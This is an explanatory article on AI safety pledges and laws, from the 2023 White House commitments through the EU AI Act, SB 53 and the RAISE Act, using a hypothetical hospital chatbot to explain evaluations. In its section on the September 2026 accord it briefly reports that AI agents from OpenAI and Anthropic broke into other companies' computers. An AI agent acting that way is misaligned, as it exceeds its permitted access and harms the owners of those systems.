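# Voluntary and binding AI safety commitments, and the evaluation of AI systems in real use

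## What counts as a commitment and what counts as an evaluation

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a company that develops AI to test its products, limit their dangers or tell others about them. An AI safety evaluation is a test or study of how dangerous a product is. Governments began to collect such promises in earnest in 2023, when the White House obtained a written set from leading developers. More followed, including those that companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, counts twelve companies that published or updated safety policies for their most advanced models in 2025. It also reports that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

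People who work on AI policy disagree about whether companies' voluntary safety commitments are enough or whether the law must require them. They also disagree about whether an evaluation should examine the model by itself or as it works among the people and institutions that use it. Engineers and lawyers use the terms in both disputes differently, so a hypothetical example helps to keep the meanings clear.

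### A hospital and its chatbot

Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text. A hospital pays for access to the model, and the hospital's IT staff use it to build a chatbot. Patients describe their symptoms to the chatbot on the hospital's website, and it advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor this week, or rest at home.

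The company's program is the model. The chatbot is a system, which Bengio and colleagues define as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. The chatbot's other components are a web page, standing instructions not to name a diagnosis, a filter on its answers and a button that calls a nurse. The European Commission counts even an interface as a system component, so a small addition can turn a model into a system.

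Deployment means putting the system to use, and the deployment context is everything around the system while it is in use, including the patients and the languages they speak, the hospital's rule about which staff read the conversations, and the nurse line that closes at ten at night. If the hospital starts closing that line at eight, a patient who presses the button at nine will reach nobody, even though the model hasn't changed.

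Lawyers classify the organizations in the same example by what each one does. *Article 3* of the EU's 2024 AI Act, published by the European Commission, defines a "provider" as one that develops a model or system and offers it under its own name, and a "deployer" as one that uses a system under its own authority. The model's developer is a provider. The hospital is a deployer, but it looks like a provider as well, because its own staff built the chatbot and it runs under the hospital's name. If the hospital had bought a finished chatbot under a vendor's brand, it would be only a deployer. Much of the debate concerns a narrower group, frontier developers, which are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and each law defines that group differently.

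### Four questions to ask of a rule

Regulators in other industries have long ranked rules by how much compulsion backs them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, set out one such scale in *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008). It starts with no regulation, followed by self-regulation, which an industry runs without formal oversight. The next level is co-regulation, in which public authorities share the work and usually keep powers in reserve. The last is rules that the state both writes and enforces. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* adds "quasi-regulation" between self-regulation and co-regulation, for cases where a government pressures businesses to comply without passing a rule. Its example is an agreement by three internet companies to block a list of child-abuse web addresses while the government was proposing to make such filtering compulsory.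 An AI company's promise to a government fits the description of quasi-regulation fairly well.

For AI it is enough to mark three points on the scale, and four questions will place most rules somewhere along it.

| | Voluntary commitment | Co-regulation | Binding requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The company, alone or in talks with a government | Legislators write the duty; industry helps to write the code or standard for meeting it | Legislators, or a regulator using powers they gave it |
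| Who checks it? | Usually the company | The company or an industry body, with an authority behind them | A public authority, or inspectors it recognises |
| What happens on breach? | Bad publicity, lost customers, pressure from governments | The authority can enforce the duty itself | Fines, orders, removal from the market |
| Who can change it? | The company, when it likes | The code's authors, usually with official approval; only legislators can change the duty | Legislators or the regulator, by a formal procedure |

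A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty for breaking it, though other law still applies, as Ofcom notes of self-regulation in general. A developer that boasted to customers of tests it never ran might face a claim for misleading them, but the claim would rest on general fair trading law rather than on the commitment. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI models in operation, lists reputation, contract and bilateral pressure as the means of enforcement under self-regulation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which is critical of these pledges, states that laboratories design the commitments, report on themselves and revise the terms without anyone else's agreement, and that no institution can compel a laboratory to withdraw a product.

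Co-regulation is the hardest of the three to recognise from outside, because part of it looks voluntary. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), since replaced, gives a classic definition. Under it, legislators set the objectives in a law and entrust companies or other recognised parties with meeting them. Those parties may agree among themselves on the practical arrangements, the Commission checks their draft agreement against the law, and the law sets out in advance what happens if someone does not comply. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI works roughly this way. *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, dates the code to 10 July 2025 and lists it under guidance and voluntary codes. A developer may decline to sign it but is still bound by the AI Act duties that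 the code explains how to meet.

Many arrangements are partly voluntary and partly binding, so a single label can mislead. A safety framework, for example, is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and states what the developer will do when a model reaches one. If a company chooses to publish such a policy, it is a voluntary commitment. But a legislature could also require every frontier developer to publish one and leave the contents to the company. The state could then penalize a company for not publishing, but the company could still weaken its thresholds later without breaking the law. Alternatively, a hospital buying the model could copy the developer's pledge into its purchase contract. No authority could fine the developer for breaking the pledge, but the hospital could sue.

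### What a pledge and a law would cover

The White House commitments of 2023 are a fair model for what a developer's pledge might contain. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks them down clause by clause. Two clauses matter most to the hospital. The first commits the developer to red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to weapons, hacking, systems that act on their own, and risks to society. The second commits it to report publicly on the model's capabilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses.

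So the hospital would get a document, which might well warn against relying on the model for medical advice, but neither clause obliges the developer to find out how the hospital's patients fare. The first version of the pledge also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the second, two months later, covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. A hospital that chose an older model to save money could be using one the pledge never covered. The developer's safety framework probably wouldn't help either, because its thresholds concern dangers such as assistance with biological weapons, and a chatbot that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion wouldn't meet them.

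A law could apply to both the developer and the hospital. It might require the developer to test the model and pass on its known limits, and the hospital to keep a nurse available, train the staff who read the conversations and store the records. Legislators can also decide in advance which kinds of misuse the law covers. The European Commission's text of the AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose, as its provider describes it, from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that one could expect of ordinary people. If the hospital intends its chatbot for adults, a mother who asks it about her baby's fever is misusing it in a foreseeable way.

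The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health or certain other grave results. If a patient with chest pain stayed at home on the chatbot's advice and died, two separate duties might apply. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), distinguishes a duty for "high-risk" AI systems from one that requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office. The first would apply only if the hospital's chatbot counted as high-risk. That is not trivial to decide, and the Commission's guidelines on the question came out as a draft in May 2026, according to DLA Piper.

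### What a test measures and what a study of patients adds

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) defines evaluation as the practice of measuring an AI system's performance or impact, and safety evaluation as the part that deals with harm. Evaluation can be exploratory, as when a doctor spends an afternoon trying to make the chatbot fail. More often the evaluators pick a target, turn it into something they can observe, measure it and compare the result with a standard. At the hospital, the target might be missed emergencies, and the evaluators could measure the share of 500 written emergency cases in which the chatbot fails to recommend an ambulance. If it misses ten, somebody has to decide whether 2% is safe enough, and whether to compare the chatbot with a nurse on the telephone, a web search or no advice at all. No measurement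 can settle those questions, which is one reason Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluation is never neutral.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to output, without its real users or setting. In a familiar example, exam writers describe a patient's age, history and symptoms and offer several answers, and the tester counts how many questions the model gets right. When the questions stay fixed so that people can compare models, the test is a benchmark. The score measures how often the model picks the answer doctors consider correct when the relevant facts are laid out in good order. This is useful to know before any patient is at risk, and the test is easy to repeat whenever the developer changes the model. The hospital could also put the same questions to its finished chatbot, including its filter and instructions. It would learn something about the system, but this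 would still be a capability evaluation because no patient took part.

A sociotechnical evaluation examines an AI system together with the people and organisations that use it and the conditions in which they use it. For example, a man with pressure in his chest may type "bad heartburn since dinner" into a chatbot, because that is what he thinks he has. He leaves out the ache in his left arm, which an exam writer would have included. The chatbot may give advice that is sensible for heartburn but dangerous for his actual condition. Or it may tell him to call an ambulance, and he may go to bed instead because he does not want a fuss. Only a sociotechnical evaluation could detect either problem.

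Part of that work is human-interaction evaluation, which measures what people do and decide. Researchers at the hospital would watch what patients tell the chatbot, ask what they understood and find out where they went next. They would also watch the staff, because a nurse who sees the chatbot's recommendation at the top of the page may stop asking her own questions, a habit that Bengio and colleagues call automation bias. A systemic-impact evaluation looks at effects on institutions, groups, markets or society. Here researchers would check whether the emergency department fills with people who have nothing wrong with them, whether patients who write in a second language get worse advice, and whether the hospital cuts its nurse line because it has a chatbot. Capability, human-interaction and systemic-impact evaluation are the three layers in the framework of Weidinger and colleagues, who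 name a hospital among the places to study AI in real use.

Some of these effects appear only after months of use, so detecting them requires post-deployment monitoring, which means continuing to collect and analyse evidence after launch.

Two other sources of evidence, independent audits and incident reports, are easy to confuse with evaluations. In an independent audit, a party the developer does not control examines whether stated safeguards exist and work. Suppose the hospital announces that every conversation about chest pain reaches a nurse within five minutes. An auditor could send test messages at midnight, check the duty roster and time the replies. This auditor should also be independent of the hospital, since the safeguard is the hospital's. The audit would establish whether messages reach a nurse within five minutes, but it would take an evaluation to establish whether that is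 soon enough. An incident report is a record of harm or serious failure that someone publishes or sends to an authority. It exists only if somebody notices the problem. If the man with heartburn dies in the night, his family may not know that he asked a chatbot. The hospital has the conversation on file but no reason to open it, and the developer does not know about him.

His case is also the reason to treat the two disputes together. Suppose the developer had promised that its model would score at least 90% on a named medical exam. Anyone with access to the model and the questions could check that promise, but the developer could have kept it even though the man died. If the developer had instead promised that its model would be safe for patients, the promise would cover him, but only a study inside the hospital could show that the developer had broken it. That study would need conversations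 and medical records that the developer does not hold and the hospital may not be free to share. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state both its goal and what evidence would count as meeting it. A legislature that turned either promise into law would face the same difficulty, because an authority can punish only a breach that it can prove.

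## What developers have promised to governments

Between July 2023 and September 2026, developers made four sets of written promises to governments, two at the White House and two at international summits in Seoul and New Delhi. Companies promised less at the summits at Bletchley Park in England and in Paris, but Bletchley brought governments into the testing of new models, and the Paris summit was the deadline for what the companies had promised in Seoul.

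| Occasion | Who signed | What they promised | By when | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight commitments, including tests before release, protection of unreleased models and public reports on capabilities and limits | At once | Nobody named, though independent experts do part of the testing | No penalty; the government planned an executive order and legislation |
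| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Governments signed a declaration; governments and developers reached a separate understanding on tests | Governments to help test new models before and after release | No deadline | Governments, if companies give them access | No penalty |
| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | All seven companies from the White House list of 2023, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai | Thresholds for severe risk, a published safety framework, and no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds | Framework by the Paris summit, February 2025 | The company, with outsiders as it sees fit | No penalty; a company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons |
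| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration | No new set of safety pledges from developers to match Seoul's | The Seoul frameworks fell due | Nobody named | No penalty |
| New Delhi, 19 February 2026 | At least Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Cohere, Gnani.ai, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sarvam AI and Soket | Aggregated statistics on how people use AI; better evaluations across languages and cultures | Statistics by the next summit, June 2027 | Nobody named; companies report on themselves | No penalty |
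| White House, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee; regular meetings on standards | No deadline | An auditor that the company engages, and its own board | No penalty; the signatories accept that law may follow |

None of the pledges in the table carries a penalty, so they differ mainly in how much they would require of a company and how easily an outsider could tell if the company broke them.

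### Eight commitments at the White House

The July 2023 list is the broadest of the four. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a White House fact sheet preserved in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, groups the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. For safety, the companies commit to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they know about managing risks with governments, academics and one another. For security, they commit to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model) and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.

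The remaining four commitments come under trust. The companies promise technical means, such as watermarks, to tell people when AI has made something. They promise public reports on what their systems can and can't do, covering security, fairness and bias. They also promise to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The testing commitment appears under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public", but companies commit only to testing. A company that tested a model, found that it gave useful help with making a pathogen, and released it anyway would have kept that promise. The promise of public reports would oblige the company to disclose the danger, which is worth something, but the list sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

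The eight commitments also differ a good deal in how easily outsiders can check them. An outsider can look for a published report or try to find the watermark in a generated picture. Protection of the weights is harder to check, because a company has good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. A failure to "prioritise" research on societal risks would also be hard to prove, since the fact sheet gives no amount of money, number of staff or share of the research budget.

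When the Biden administration presented the list, it was already drafting an executive order and said it would pursue legislation with both parties. It had also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments, so the list was partly a draft for any international commitments that followed.

### Seoul and the promise to stop

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection of essays on the summits, Singh writes that the summit focused on the existential risks of frontier AI, meaning dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future. She credits it with creating safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models, and a process for producing scientific reports. The survey by Bengio and colleagues came out of that process.

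Governments and developers also reached an understanding at Bletchley that governments should help test new models before and after release. This brought in a tester that did not work for the developer. But it gave governments no power to demand a model, so a company could refuse to hand one over or do so too late for the results to affect the launch.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most demanding of the pledges. Sixteen companies signed at the time, from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they reaffirmed almost every item on the White House list but softened some of them. For example, a 2023 commitment to share information became one "to work toward information sharing". They also added a procedure that was not on the White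 House list.

Under that procedure, a company first sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. It has to explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It then assesses its models against the thresholds before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards and continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. The company commits not to develop or deploy the model if no safeguard can bring the risk below the threshold.

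Suppose a company sets its limit at a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, and its testers find that a new model can do this. The company adds a filter that blocks such requests, spends a month trying to get around it, and concludes that very few people could. It can then release the model without breaking its promise. If the filter and every other safeguard had failed, the company would have had to abandon a model on which it might have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. None of the other pledges in the table could, on its own terms, require a developer to abandon a product.

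The weak point is that the company makes every decision in the example: it sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the filter. Its home government may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". The company must explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks "if at all", so it could truthfully answer that none do. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. A company whose model had crossed a threshold could therefore try to move the threshold, publish an explanation and go ahead.

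That last provision is fairly reasonable, because researchers in 2024 had only rough ways to measure most of these dangers, and a company that could never revise its thresholds might be bound to a bad test. The provision also leaves a public record that critics can use. Still, a promise to stop at a threshold is much weaker if the company can change the threshold, and the Seoul text is closer to this weaker promise.

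Other parts of the pledge are easier for an outsider to check. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which rules out thresholds too vague to test. They promised to disclose how they were implementing the commitments, though they could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Each company also had to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, which is the easiest part to check because anyone could look for the document.

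The Seoul text allows for some study of AI in use. The signatories agreed that risk assessments should consider the context in which a company deploys its models, and that thresholds could refer to that context. A developer could have set a threshold for a model that advises hospital patients. But the frameworks had to focus on severe risks, and the pledge did not require developers to find out what happened when hospitals used their models.

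### From extreme risk to everyday use

The summits' focus had begun to shift by the time the Seoul frameworks were due. Singh describes the Paris agenda as broader than those of earlier summits, covering public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure. The AI Now Institute (2026), a research group that studies the AI industry's power, also describes the public interest as central to the Paris meeting. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Developers made no new safety commitments in Paris comparable to those they had made in Seoul.

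The change went further at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations, this time including both the United States and China, adopted a non-binding declaration on matters such as wider access to AI and its use in health care and education. Developers made a separate pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February 2026.

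The list of signatories may be incomplete. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, names the eleven companies in the table but introduces them with the word "including". Four of the eleven are Indian: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The eleven also include all of the seven companies that signed at the White House in 2023 except Inflection.

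The companies made two commitments. *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (IANS, 2026) gives the title of the first as "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage". Under it, the companies are to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can see the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. According to The Asia Group, the deadline is the next summit. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that companies could also share the data through international collaborations.

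This was the first of the pledges to commit developers to publishing evidence about how people use their products. How much anyone would learn from it depends on which figures a company picks. If a developer reported that 6% of its conversations in a country concerned health, up from 4% the year before, a health ministry would learn, perhaps for the first time, that many people now take their symptoms to a chatbot, but not whether the advice was good or whether anyone followed it. Aggregated data also hides individual cases by design, so the ministry could not see that the man from the hospital example had typed "bad heartburn" and stayed at home.

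The second commitment is "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". Companies are to work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise to evaluate AI in languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. A chatbot that recognises an emergency in English may well miss it when a patient describes the same pain with a Hindi idiom, and an English benchmark would not reveal the problem.

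A "contextual" evaluation could be either a capability evaluation or a sociotechnical one. To test capability in Hindi, a company could translate a medical exam, change the names and foods, and put the questions to its model. A sociotechnical evaluation could involve watching Hindi-speaking patients use a chatbot at a clinic in Lucknow and finding out what they did afterwards, which would cost far more. IANS reports that the commitment preserves flexibility in tools and methods, so a company could meet it with the translated exam.

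The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme that grew out of the G7. Companies describe their own practices under the framework, and no outside body is responsible for checking those descriptions against what the companies did.

People at the summit disagreed about the pledge's value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign. He hoped that binding international agreements would follow, but Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his summit address. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, complained that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors with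 more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

Brakel has a point about the text. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to look for severe dangers and, in extreme cases, to stop, whereas the New Delhi signatories promised to measure how their systems are used and to broaden their tests. The 2024 commitments remained in place, but governments were now asking for something different.

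### The accord of September 2026

Extreme risk returned to the government agenda in Washington rather than at a summit. In early August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish its rulebook and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about it. The public therefore cannot use the rules to judge anyone's conduct.

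The one-page accord that followed on 29 September is public. According to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), President Trump posted it on his social network after a lunch with industry executives. Its title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

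Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among the guests who did not sign. Both companies had joined the pledges of 2023, 2024 and February 2026, so the accord covers fewer of the large developers than any of its predecessors.

The accord describes four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes them at length:

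1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and sees that the company deals with what they reveal.

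The mention of hacking reflects events that summer. Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' computers.

Reporters disagreed about how firmly the companies had committed to the four layers. Republic World writes that the accord "mandates" them. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, calls them a suggestion, quoting the word "should". The National Law Review, a legal news site, also lists the layers as things that companies "should" do. On this reading, the signatories only recommended the layers but promised to hold meetings, since Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices.

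The signatories first describe what any frontier developer ought to do and then commit themselves to it. They close by calling the controls and audits critical, whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The earlier pledges are more direct. In 2023 the companies "commit to" each item, and in Seoul they say they "will" assess risks and "commit not to" develop or deploy a model they cannot make safe enough. The Seoul text uses "should" for finer points, such as consulting governments about thresholds.

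Nobody can enforce the accord whether it says "should" or "will", so the choice of verb matters mainly in public arguments, though in a statute or contract it can decide a case. If one of the six companies has no outside auditor in a year, it can cite "should" and its critics can cite "committed". Without a deadline, neither side could show that the company was late.

The details missing from the accord probably matter more than its verbs. The National Law Review observes that the signatories left open who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use, and whether anyone outside the company will read the report. The accord puts no federal agency in charge of supervising the signatories. A company could hire an audit firm that gets most of its income from that company, limit the work to two weeks, keep the findings private, and announce that it had passed. The public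 would have trouble distinguishing this from a proper audit.

Even a good audit would be limited, because an auditor assessing whether controls operate as intended takes the company's intentions as given, as in the midnight test of the hospital's nurse line. The accord also contains no thresholds and no promise to stop. The board committee must make sure the company fixes problems, but the National Law Review points out that the signatories never state what the committee must do about a serious one.

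The accord goes beyond Seoul on one point. At Seoul, companies had only to explain what part outsiders played, if any. Five of the same companies now accept that an independent outsider should examine their safeguards and that directors should read the results. This was not new for Anthropic and OpenAI, which, as Eastland notes, had already committed to independent evaluators. The signatories also acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but the 2026 wording does not commit anyone to seek legislation. The Biden administration had announced in 2023 that it would do so.

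By October 2026, developers had made promises about extreme dangers and about everyday use in separate documents with different signatories. The New Delhi commitments concern real users but hardly mention harm to them. The accord's first layer extends to deployment, but the dangers it names are weapons and intrusions into computer systems. Neither document would lead anyone to discover a case like that of the patient who stayed at home with chest pain.

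### Geneva, June 2027

The next summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss government's two priorities for it are to use AI for prosperity and progress for all and to foster trustworthy, responsible and safe use. These priorities are broad enough to cover the subjects of both the Seoul and New Delhi summits, and the organisers describe the plan as deliberately open to new developments.

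Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. Her job includes shaping its scientific and practical focus and encouraging initiatives. Before it opens, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in consultations called "Road to Geneva". The Swiss Federal Council, the country's executive, said in its early plans that a summit would let it highlight international law and fundamental rights, which suggests more interest in legal duties than New Delhi showed. The August 2026 announcement contains no new pledge for developers to sign and no plan to review the old ones. Swissinfo reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit, in 2028.

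The Geneva summit in June 2027 is also the deadline for developers to publish the usage statistics they promised in New Delhi. Anyone will then be able to see which signatories have done so.

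## What binding rules require and what lawmakers propose

Developers of the most powerful AI models already have legal duties in the European Union and California, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law, but its members have introduced several bills, and President Trump has set up voluntary tests by executive order.

| Law | Which developers | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
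|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed for a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; guard the model against theft | The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
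| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | The state's emergency services office receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same framework and model reports; report critical incidents; file a disclosure statement | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

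The operations in the second column are the arithmetic steps used to train a model. A developer knows roughly how many there will be before the model can be tested, so the number is a convenient trigger for legal requirements, though only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the AI Act can cover a developer that neither state law covers.

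### Europe's duties and the code that explains them

A model has "systemic risk" under the AI Act if it is so capable that its harmful effects could spread widely and damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks it poses across the Union. Companies made similar promises at the White House in 2023, but under the Act the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of the model and impose a fine.

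Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how far a company must reduce a risk. The code of practice for general-purpose AI fills in some of that detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, academics and campaigners, and the Commission then approved it. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each new model.

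Until Europe has a formal technical standard, a developer can rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55. A developer that does not sign the code has to convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta therefore has the same duties as a signatory such as Anthropic for any model with systemic risk, but it has to show in its own way that it meets them.

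Like the Seoul pledge, this form of co-regulation has the weakness that each signatory chooses the level of risk it considers acceptable. But the AI Office can read the company's reasoning and ask for more, whereas nobody had the authority to question it under the pledge.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law requires large companies to publish a safety framework, which companies had promised at Seoul to do voluntarily. It lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as thresholds for catastrophic risk, but each company decides what to write about them and must then follow its own framework.

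Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for help with biological weapons, but skips the test for one release. Under the Seoul pledge, the developer would risk bad publicity. Under SB 53, the attorney general could also sue for up to $1 million. However, the developer could probably avoid the penalty by removing the promise before skipping the test, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

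California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, finds the same definition in New York's law, along with identical requirements for frameworks and model reports. Harm to one heart patient whom a chatbot wrongly told to go to bed would fall far below that threshold. The AI Act covers smaller harms, since a single death can count as a serious incident.

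New York's law was originally harsher. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, the amendments she signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to the figures in the table.

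New York has a rulemaking power that California lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write its own rules. If developers start publishing frameworks too vague to check, the office may be able to demand more detail without a new statute.

A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $600 million under the AI Act, but no more than $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. A $1 million fine would hardly matter to a developer that spends billions on a model, so SB 53 must depend heavily on embarrassment and the prospect of fines for repeated violations.

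Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal proposals of June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related state statutes.

California legislators have also proposed rules on who should check AI systems. The 2025 drafts of SB 813 and AB 1405 would, respectively, let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and require AI auditors to register with the state. Members of Congress have since taken up a similar idea.

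### Voluntary tests that might become compulsory

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. It gave federal agencies 60 days to prepare classified tests of how well a model can hack into computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

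The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating company can ask the government whether a model is covered and, if so, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order sets no date for the public release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

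The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new models. Some lawyers still expect it to have a somewhat similar effect. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become "de facto standards of care".

Suppose six large developers submit their models to the NSA and a seventh does not. Criminals then use the seventh developer's model to shut down a power grid. The grid's owner sues and asks in court why the developer skipped a test that the other six took. After one such case, general counsels would advise developers to take part, even though the order would still be voluntary.

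Secrecy adds to the pressure because, as Ropes & Gray points out, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets a classified threshold, and the public canncomment on the criteria. A company would have to ask the NSA and would have trouble disputing the answer. The law firm also expects that early access could give some partners a commercial advantage, so developers and their customers would have reasons to stay on good terms with the officials who help choose those partners.

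This argument is a forecast that Ropes & Gray made in June, before the agencies had settled the terms. A real licensing authority can refuse permission and punish a company that goes ahead anyway, but the order creates neither power. It also doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of control, so a developer could satisfy the NSA and still release a model that was dangerous in other ways. The evidence of licensing in practice would be much stronger if a developer had delayed or abandoned a release because officials objected.

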